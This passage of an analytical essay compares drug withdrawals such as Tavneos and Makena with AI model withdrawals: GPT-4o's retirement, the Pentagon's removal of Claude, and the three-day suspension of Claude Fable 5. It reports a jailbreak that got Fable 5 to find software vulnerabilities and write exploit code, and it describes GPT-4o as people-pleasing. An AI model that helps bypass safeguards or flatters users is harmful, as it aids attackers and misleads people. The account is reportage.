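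Amgen's database showed about 31 serious liver events per 1,000 patient-years. Most were abnormal blood tests that returned to normal, and every case of vanishing bile ducts began within 90 days of starting treatment. Frequent blood tests in the first months could catch many injuries early, and the label has recommended more of them since May 29, 2026. Some patients would probably still be harmed, because doctors do not always test on schedule. The database also counts only the events that people report.

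Tavneos may well help some patients, particularly those who tolerate steroids badly, but Amgen lacks the proof the law requires and is unlikely to get it soon. A study the FDA required in 2021, mainly to check safety, had enrolled only 21 of its planned 300 patients as of the company's latest annual report.

The charge of untrue statements is harder still for Amgen to answer, because it does not depend on whether the drug works. CDER argues that if a company could keep its approval after the FDA discovered a deception, others would have a reason to deceive. That is right about incentives, but the burden of enforcing the rule would fall on patients who had no part in what ChemoCentryx did.

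### Why fight for 1 percent of revenue?

Tavneos sales were $459 million in 2025, about 1 percent of Amgen's revenue, and its chief executive called the drug "a very small product." AstraZeneca had given up Andexxa, and analysts assured investors that Amgen could easily do without Tavneos.

The percentage understates what Amgen would lose. Tavneos sales grew 62 percent in 2025, and forecasts of peak annual sales ranged from $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion, according to BioSpace (2026). Amgen valued its Tavneos-related assets at $2.4 billion at the end of March 2026, nearly all of it tied to the American market. If the drug left that market, Amgen would have to write off much of what it paid for ChemoCentryx.

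Delay also benefits a company because it can keep selling the drug. Amgen reported Tavneos sales of $150 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, in the same quarter that the FDA proposed withdrawal and the journal retracted the trial. Legal fees and a new analysis cost very little compared with sales of that size. A contest could realistically last a long time, too. BioSpace pointed to the withdrawal of certain women's health drugs, which the FDA took 23 years to decide on and then postponed by three months.

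Amgen may still be sincere in its confidence in the drug. Patient groups also support the drug. The Eosinophilic & Rare Disease Cooperative told the FDA that withdrawal would cause "serious, lasting harm," and the Vasculitis Foundation pointed to the dangers of the alternatives. Patients described years of damage from steroids, though their accounts have the same limits as those of Avastin's users.

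### Europe finishes first

The European Union began its review on January 29, 2026, the day after Amgen's refusal. On June 25, its medicines committee recommended revoking the authorization, and the European Commission made the recommendation binding on August 4, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Tavneos* (2026). The process took 187 days. The committee found that the trial data were "incorrect and misleading" and that later studies could not replace them. It told doctors to start no new patients on Tavneos, move existing patients to other treatments and keep testing their livers until they had stopped taking the drug.

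The British regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced the result of its own review on September 1. It barred new patients from starting Tavneos but let existing ones continue during a six-month "managed withdrawal period" ending on March 1, 2027 (BioSpace, *Tavneos no longer available for new patients in UK*, 2026). Amgen objected to that decision as well, though another company, CSL Vifor, sells the drug in the UK.

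European officials could act without holding a trial-like hearing. They also faced less commercial resistance, because the United States accounted for 92 percent of Tavneos sales.

Tavneos was still on sale in the United States in November 2026, more than nine months after Amgen's refusal. Doctors had become more cautious, and third-quarter sales fell 2 percent from the year before, to $105 million, while volume fell 9 percent. In its results of November 3, Amgen said only that it continues "to engage" with the FDA. The agency does not appear to have ruled on the hearing request by December 2026. In the Makena case, it took 257 days to grant a hearing after receiving the evidence. At the same pace, it would rule on the Tavneos request in early April 2027.

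On November 18 the White House withdrew its nominee for FDA Commissioner, Heidi Overton (Gardner 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Analysts did not expect this to disrupt the agency, and an acting commissioner can rule on Amgen's hearing request. If the request is granted, the hearing must still take place.

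## GPT-4o, Claude at the Pentagon and Claude Fable 5: access to AI models withdrawn

Like drugs, AI models may become entrenched as users, businesses and institutions come to depend on them. Three events in 2025 and 2026 offer some early evidence. OpenAI retired one of its own products, the Pentagon stopped using a supplier, and the Commerce Department imposed an export control that it lifted 18 days later. None of these events was a license revocation, because the models were not licensed.

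### GPT-4o: removed, restored and retired

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users objected strongly, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to GPT-4o and describes its style as people-pleasing.

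In a notice dated January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to newer models. It had since given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in the notice.

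The 0.1 percent figure makes attachment to GPT-4o look weaker than it was. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so if OpenAI counted all of them, 0.1 percent is probably hundreds of thousands of people. The share was also low partly because OpenAI had brought the model back in August only for paying subscribers.

Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described how hard some users found it to give up the model. But this time OpenAI went ahead. Users had had six months to try the replacements, whereas in August they had lost the old model just as the new one arrived. Those six months worked much like a wind-down period, though OpenAI had not planned them as one.

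OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. Businesses with products that ran on GPT-4o did not have to change anything on February 13. The retirement therefore provides evidence about the habits of people who chat with a model, but very little about companies that have built on one.

On March 11, less than a month later, OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models whose improvements were supposed to make up for losing GPT-4o. Drug companies rarely replace their products so quickly. Fast turnover may keep any single model from becoming entrenched, although people can still come to depend on the company supplying them.

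### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began over the terms of a $200 million defense contract that Anthropic announced in July 2025. Under the contract, Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified government networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses," and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

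On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He made the designation formal on March 3. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

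A safety regulator usually acts because a product does something dangerous. The Pentagon objected that Claude might refuse to do things the military wanted. It was also acting as a customer, so most of the people who had to give up Claude worked for the Pentagon or its contractors.

Many Pentagon staff and contractors did not want to stop using Claude. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), published on March 19, reported that they thought it was better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to return to Claude because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle. One contractor said that xAI's model Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said staff were now using Excel to do by hand some tasks they had used Claude for.

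Replacing Claude also meant rebuilding systems that depended on it. Maven, a Palantir platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Military Times that the cost of replacement would be substantial and that certifying a new system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. He gave no cost estimate, and contractors may have an interest in making the change sound difficult. Another senior official said that developers should not have relied on a single tool.

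The Pentagon made some allowance for these problems. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*, an internal memo allowed exemptions beyond the six months for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative." A unit seeking one had to submit a risk management plan and get approval from senior leaders. The memo prioritized removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Contractors had to certify compliance, which could be hard for a company that did not know whether its software included code from Anthropic.

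#### Past the deadline

The six months ran out in late August. On September 11, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* on what officials still planned to move. On October 5, the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products," 220 days after Trump's directive and more than five weeks after the deadline.

The statement came in reply to the BBC's questions about continued use. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people familiar with the matter said the department had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, said that Claude's place in Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly and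 that such tools "are not just plug and play."

The Pentagon's use of Claude may also have ended less completely than the statement suggested. On November 20 a CNBC interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, whether it was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," nor for the uses Anthropic refused to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer doesn't rule out other uses, though he may not have chosen his words carefully.

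Entrenchment probably explains much of the delay, but the war contributed too. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's directive, and commanders had good reason not to change their tools mid-campaign. Staff who thought the ban might not last also had little reason to hurry. Still, seven months is well short of the 12 to 18 that Saunders had suggested for certifying a replacement. The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI during the dispute, and some military departments expanded their use of OpenAI's tools. Claude was hard to remove after about a year of use, but a determined customer with other suppliers could do it.

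### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation, calling the government's action "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious," as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to pause the other designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly. While both cases continued, Anthropic could not sign new defense contracts but could keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

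Anthropic gained little from delay because, unlike a drug company contesting an ordinary withdrawal, it had to fight while its customer was already removing the product.

On August 27 the California judge, Rita Lin, set aside the designation before her. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. She held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

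The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company meant well, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

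That is a broad reading, since every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing on October 13 that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor. But the Pentagon had a real concern, because a military that builds its operations around a model needs to know whether the model will refuse an order and whether the supplier might later add restrictions.

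Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had not given it notice or a chance to respond. He had found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its petition that the majority treated the procedural failings as harmless because a response would not have changed his decision. The same court was much stricter with the FDA in 1974, when it threw out the *Hess & Clark* order because the companies had not had a chance to dispute the evidence. The laws are different, and judges usually defer more to the government on national security. Still, the right to a hearing offers little protection if officials can excuse not holding one by showing that they had already made up their minds.

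On November 18, the government opposed the rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the August and September rulings both stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but other federal agencies may use it.

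Anthropic has said the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. That is many times the value of the $200 million contract. Anthropic was suing over the designation and so had a reason to estimate high, but large losses are plausible because other customers may well avoid a supplier that the government calls a security risk.

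### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: stopped after three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

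At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the ban covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

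The government's order was about foreigners, but it had the same effect as a general shutdown. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. It describes the directive as the first known use of export controls for such a purpose.

#### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic said that the government's letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and that the government had learned of their report. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

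Anthropic argued that this was too minor to justify stopping the model. It tested older and less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and many found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the same demonstration code. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

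If those tests were sound, removing Fable 5 did little to stop others from doing what Amazon's researchers had done. But the tests were Anthropic's own, and the government could reasonably worry about what else the technique might make the model do. A gap in the safeguards matters more when a model has abilities that others lack, and after three days nobody knew how far this gap extended. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. These concerns are a fair argument for a brief suspension while experts investigate, but they do not explain why the government gave no written reasons.

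Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted that power to come from a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, and said that the June 12 order met none of those standards. A license with clear rules for suspension could provide such a process.

#### The terms of return

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for two weeks on a fix. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily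 strong. If so, the safeguards were already strong when the government acted, which helps the company's case.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, on June 26, for a set of US organizations, even though it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. Officials evidently trusted these users more than they trusted the restrictions on the public version. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

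The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic had promised to:

- give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models;
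- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Most of these commitments go well beyond the flaw Amazon had found. Anthropic said some of them continued its earlier work with the government, so we cannot tell how much it conceded to get its models back. But a company whose newest product is off the market has a strong reason to agree to terms, much as a drug company has a reason to settle when its drug is suspended.

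Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. Like Califano's test for phenformin, the scale measures the severity and likelihood of harm, but it leaves out what users would lose if the product disappeared at once, which he also considered. A government would need to consider that loss too before it suspended a model.

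*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Comparing the three

| | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the decision | 15 months at first removal, about 20 at the retirement notice | About a year | 3 days |
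| Who decided | OpenAI | The president and defense secretary | The Commerce Department, with Anthropic extending the ban to everyone |
| Main stated reason | Few remaining users and better replacements | Anthropic's limits on military use | A possible way around the safeguards |
| Time allowed | 15 days for the final retirement | Six months | None |
| Time from decision to end of access | 15 days | About seven months | Same day |
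| Substitutes | Newer ChatGPT models | Rival models, after certification and rebuilding | Older Claude models and rivals |
| Outcome | Gone from ChatGPT but still in the API | Excluded from defense work, with litigation pending | Both restored, Mythos 5 to selected users |

The Pentagon case is the best evidence of entrenchment. Its leaders wanted Claude gone and had authority over the people using it, yet they missed their own deadline and had to allow exemptions. The difficulty came more from having to rebuild and recertify the systems around Claude than from affection for it. GPT-4o's users were personally attached to the model, strongly enough that OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw it in August, but OpenAI still retired it in February.

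Fable 5 is the least informative case on entrenchment, because three days gave users little time to come to rely on it. Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people," but that presumably counts everyone who could have used the model. Its suspension shows how quickly a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, whereas withdrawing a drug can require collecting it from pharmacies and helping patients change treatment. The models came back because the company and the government reached an agreement, and there is little sign that user pressure was decisive.

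The three events in the table differ in too many other ways to establish that models become harder to remove the longer people use them. GPT-4o had been in use longer than Claude at the Pentagon but took much less time to remove, probably because OpenAI controlled the product and its users only had to pick another model. Users also face very different demands when they lose a consumer chatbot, a military system or a three-day-old model.

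The three cases also don't include the situation that matters most for a license, where a regulator tries to remove a model for safety reasons after businesses and the public have come to depend on it, and its developer fights to keep it. In each case, users could also switch to other models. If a safety problem affected every leading model at once, users would have far fewer alternatives, and a regulator could expect much more resistance than OpenAI, Hegseth or the Commerce Department met.

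## Why withdrawal is slow and when it is fast

How long a product takes to leave the market depends partly on when you start counting. The table below measures the time from the first serious sign that a drug or vaccine might be harmful or ineffective, or that its approval was based on bad information.

| Product | First serious warning | Formal proposal or request | End of US sales | Who ended them |
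|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | By 1959, a report of lactic acidosis | May 1977 | October 1977 | Health secretary, by suspension |
| Vioxx | March 2000, more heart attacks in a trial | None | September 2004 | Merck |
| Midodrine | None, but required trials were missing | August 2010 | Still on sale | Nobody |
| Avastin for breast cancer | November 2009, weak trial results | December 2010 | November 2011, for this use only | FDA |
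| Makena | March 2019, failed trial | October 2020 | April 2023 | FDA |
| Pepaxto | May 2021, failed trial | July 2023 | October 2021 | Oncopeptides, at the FDA's request |
| Andexxa | By November 2024, more clots in a trial | No formal proposal | December 2025 | AstraZeneca |
| Elevidys | March 2025, a death from liver failure | July 2025 | Brief pause in July 2025, lasting stop for patients who cannot walk | Sarepta |
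| Ixchiq | May 2025, reports of serious illness | August 2025 | August 2025 | FDA, by suspension |
| Tavneos | May 2025, an undisclosed first analysis | January 2026 request, April 2026 proposal | Still on sale in November 2026 | Nobody |

The measured length of a withdrawal can depend heavily on the starting point. Phenformin left the market about 18 years after the 1959 report, but one year after the advisory committee's vote. Vioxx left the market four and a half years after the VIGOR results and one week after the APPROVe results.

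### Recognizing, deciding and completing

Some of this time goes to recognizing a problem, some to deciding to act on it, and some to completing the legal procedure. Three companies have defended an accelerated approval through to a final decision, and their cases have dates for each stage. In months:

| | Approval to failed or weak trial | Trial result to proposed withdrawal | Proposal to withdrawal |
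|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin for breast cancer | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| Makena | 97 | 19 | 30 |
| Pepaxto | 2 | 26 | 8 |

In each of these cases, another stage took longer than the legal procedure. Makena kept its approval for about twelve years, and two-thirds of that time went to finding out whether it worked. Pepaxto's long wait for a withdrawal proposal mattered less than its length suggests, because Oncopeptides had already stopped selling the drug.

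A faster withdrawal procedure would have made little difference for two other drugs. Merck withdrew Vioxx as soon as it had a clear result, so nearly all the delay occurred while people disagreed about whether there was a problem. ChemoCentryx did not tell the FDA about the first analysis of its Tavneos trial, and the drug was on sale for more than three years before the agency found out.

### What larger studies found

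Ten cases are too few to show how long a withdrawal typically takes. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that any country had withdrawn since 1950 because of side effects. The median time from the first published report of the side effect to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs the delay was 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

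The evidence behind these withdrawals was usually thin. For 71 percent of the drugs, the best available evidence was individual case reports, and only 7 percent had a randomized trial or a systematic review. Countries often disagreed, since 39 percent of the drugs left the market in only one country.

Doctors reported side effects sooner for newer drugs, but Onakpoya and colleagues did not find that earlier reports led to quicker action afterward. Newer drugs also seemed to leave the market sooner after launch, partly because the study ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within nine years.

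The study covers only withdrawn drugs, so its six-year median is also not the usual delay after a warning. Many other drugs probably had similar reports and stayed on sale, some of them rightly.

Drugs with accelerated approval give a clearer measure of withdrawal speed because they have a specific trial to pass or fail. These trials often run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the US health department's inspector general, covered 278 approvals that the FDA's drug center had granted since 1992. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

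The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may well work, so the money was not necessarily all wasted. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, a newer count, found 24 overdue requirements at the start of 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but one was almost five years late.

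A late confirmatory trial may be a mild warning sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that cancer drugs with weak early results took a median of 3.8 years to reach full approval or withdrawal, compared with 2.6 years for the others. Withdrawal seems to come sooner when the trial starts early. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 31 cancer uses that lost accelerated approval, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. But times in the two groups overlapped a lot, and companies that start trials early may differ in other ways.

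#### After a trial fails

*Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) followed 18 approved uses of cancer drugs for which the required trial had failed or never been finished. By July 2021, companies had voluntarily given up 11 of them, the FDA had revoked one (Avastin for breast cancer), and six remained on the label. For the approvals that ended, the median time from the bad news about the trial to withdrawal was 1.6 years, with a range from three months to almost four years. These figures exclude the lung cancer drug Iressa. The FDA restricted it within six months, but its maker took another eight years to give up the approval.

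Outside cancer, withdrawal after a failed trial has been rarer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) examined 57 uses approved between 1992 and 2018. Eight had a confirmatory trial that failed to verify a benefit, and by January 2022 only one had lost its approval for that reason, more than eleven years after it was granted. Makena became the second in 2023. In at least three of the eight cases, though, the company had another trial that showed a benefit.

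Withdrawals of cancer drugs appear to be getting faster. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to the year of approval, the later figure has the same bias as the figures for the newest drugs in the study of side effects, because a drug approved in 2020 could not yet have taken nine years to be withdrawn. The number of withdrawals has clearly risen, though, since Tibau and colleagues found that 24 of the 31 occurred in the most recent five years.

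Doctors often prescribe a drug less before the FDA withdraws its approval. In *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023) studied five uses of cancer drugs that later lost approval. The drugs made up 35.5 percent of new treatments for the relevant patients before the failed trial was published, and 15.7 percent between publication and withdrawal. These figures are approximate because one drug's trial was published after the withdrawal. The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn* reports similar declines from a study of insurance claims.

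A slow withdrawal therefore does less harm than it would if doctors ignored the evidence. But thousands of patients can still start a drug after it has failed its trial, and doctors do not always respond to a warning, as the Vioxx label showed.

### Companies that leave quietly

Most companies don't fight the withdrawal of an accelerated approval. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum), a conference abstract from a consultancy, reports that 14 percent of the accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to 2025 ended in withdrawal, and that the maker asked for it in 92 percent of those cases. Avastin and Makena are famous because their makers fought, so anyone who studies only contested cases like these will think that companies usually resist.

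Eli Lilly gave up its drug Lartruvo about three months after a trial found that the drug did not extend patients' lives, although sarcoma was its only approved use. The fertility drug Luveris lost its approval in 2016 because its maker never completed the required study. Pfizer's painkiller Celebrex lost one minor use in 2012 for the same reason. Brennan listed the Luveris and Celebrex withdrawals in an article about Makena, and few people outside the industry are likely to have noticed them.

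It can be hard to tell why a company withdrew a drug. In December 2011 the FDA asked GlaxoSmithKline to give up one use of Bexxar, a lymphoma drug, because the company had not completed a required study. The company later took Bexxar off the market altogether, citing lack of demand. Onakpoya and colleagues excluded 75 products withdrawn for commercial reasons, but some of their makers may also have wanted to avoid a dispute about safety.

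Voluntary withdrawals can be slow. The cancer withdrawals took a median of 1.6 years, and nearly all of them were voluntary. The contested cases took about 24 months from trial result to withdrawal for Avastin, 34 for Pepaxto and 49 for Makena. Contesting the withdrawal may have added between five months and two and a half years to the usual delay, but three cases are too few for a firm estimate.

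Voluntary withdrawals also let the company choose the timing. According to Pink Sheet's *Makena*, when Covis offered to withdraw Makena, CDER still wanted a formal order because an order would set a definite date and remove the generic versions at the same time.

Lists of withdrawals leave out drugs that should have been withdrawn but were not. The six cancer uses that stayed on the label despite failed trials may include some of these drugs, as well as useful drugs whose trials were badly designed.

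### How much of the delay is doubt?

The simplest explanation for slow withdrawal is that nobody is sure the drug should be withdrawn. This fits Vioxx well, since the VIGOR trial could not distinguish harm caused by Vioxx from protection provided by naproxen. It also fits midodrine, since the FDA was missing trial results and had no negative ones.

But phenformin came off the market quickly once Califano took up the case, even though estimates of its death rate varied widely. The FDA suspended Ixchiq, while European regulators kept it available after looking at much the same reports. In both U.S. cases, the official making the decision could stop sales on incomplete evidence and was willing to do so.

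Clear evidence doesn't guarantee withdrawal either. Avastin also had accelerated approval for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The confirmatory trial found that it delayed tumor growth but did not help patients live longer or improve their quality of life. The FDA still gave it full approval for that use, as Gyawali and colleagues describe. Yet the FDA withdrew Avastin's approval for breast cancer, where it had also delayed tumor growth without lengthening survival. There may be good medical reasons for the difference, such as the shortage of treatments for glioblastoma, but it is hard for outsiders to predict what the FDA will do after a failed trial. Pink Sheet's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur himself has said the FDA should explain better why it doesn't always seek withdrawal.

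Doubt therefore explains the time it takes to recognize a problem better than it explains what happens after a good trial has failed.

### Sales and hearings

In Vivo's *N Of 2* points out that Genentech and Covis gained more time to sell their drugs by asking for a hearing. Amgen has kept selling Tavneos while it resists withdrawal.

Revenue can't be a company's only reason for resisting or accepting withdrawal. Merck gave up Vioxx despite its large sales, and Oncopeptides fought for Pepaxto when it had no American sales. Merck feared lawsuits, and Sarepta needed the FDA's cooperation on other treatments. A company weighs the income from delay against risks like these, which can outweigh it.

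The right to a hearing lets manufacturers profit from delay. Europe, which doesn't require a trial-like hearing, revoked the authorization for Tavneos before the FDA had decided whether to hold one. But Avastin's case also included a hearing and took only eleven months, so the right to a hearing doesn't by itself explain why Makena's took thirty.

The recent rise in cancer withdrawals also happened without a new procedure. Six of the 11 voluntary withdrawals that Gyawali and colleagues counted took place in 2021, before Congress changed the law. In April of that year, the FDA asked its cancer advisory committee to review six drug uses whose trials had failed. The committee voted to end two of them, and the companies withdrew both within three months. Public attention from the regulator seems to have been enough to prompt the withdrawals.

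Hearing rights may matter more for the cases the FDA never brings. Officials who expect years of argument may settle for a new label, as they did with Vioxx. Nobody can count those decisions, so the dates of actual hearings probably understate how much hearing rights hinder withdrawal.

### Patients, doctors and substitutes

Patients who believe a drug helped them are the most visible opponents of withdrawal, but they have had mixed success, as with midodrine and Avastin. They seem to have more influence when there is no good trial to weigh against their experience.

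Doctors' support helped save midodrine, but it can fail to save a drug whose maker no longer wants to defend it. In spring 2021 the FDA's cancer committee voted 7 to 2 to keep the approval of Roche's drug atezolizumab for a type of breast cancer. The main American cancer guidelines gave that use their strongest recommendation, but it had lost its approval by September.

Guidelines can keep a drug in use after its approval ends, as they did with Avastin. Gyawali and colleagues found that by May 2021 the guidelines had deleted only three of 14 cancer uses with failed trials.

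Whether a drug has substitutes matters most when it works for at least some people and the dispute is over how much risk those people should accept. But substitutes alone don't determine whether or how quickly a drug is withdrawn. Makena lost its approval even though it was the only approved drug for its purpose. Vioxx stayed on sale for more than four years after the first trial warning, despite dozens of substitutes, including ordinary ibuprofen.

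### The FDA's reputation

An agency that withdraws a drug may have to admit that it was wrong to approve it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has studied how such concerns shape the FDA's behavior, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the agency's reputation is the main source of its power and also one of the limits on it. *Reputation FDA's Version*, Asterisk's review of the book, describes the audiences on which that reputation depends: the public, Congress, drug companies, and scientists and other experts. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said that the public trusts the FDA because people believe it has kept them safe and "generally 'gets it right.'"

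On this account, withdrawing a drug can damage the FDA's reputation, because the public may wonder why the agency approved it and companies may doubt that an approval will last. But leaving a dangerous drug on sale can do even more damage, as happened with Vioxx. Officials therefore have reason to hesitate while a problem is disputed and to act once the harm is widely known.

Some of the drug cases suggest that officials are reluctant to reverse themselves. Before Merck withdrew Vioxx, an FDA manager objected that David Graham's conclusions conflicted with the agency's position on the drug's high dose. An advisory committee's vote gives officials some protection if they have to reverse a decision, which may be one reason the FDA waited for committees on Makena and Pepaxto. The agency goes against its committees only about one time in five, according to a study that Brennan cites.

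Other cases fit less well. The FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer over its advisory committee's objection, then moved to withdraw that approval less than three years later. The reversal was embarrassing, but Pazdur, who ran the cancer office throughout, argued for it himself. Changes of personnel may still make reversals easier. The agency asked Sarepta to stop selling Elevidys after Prasad had replaced Marks, who had widened the drug's approval. This one case is only suggestive, especially since two boys had died after the approval was widened, which could also explain the request.

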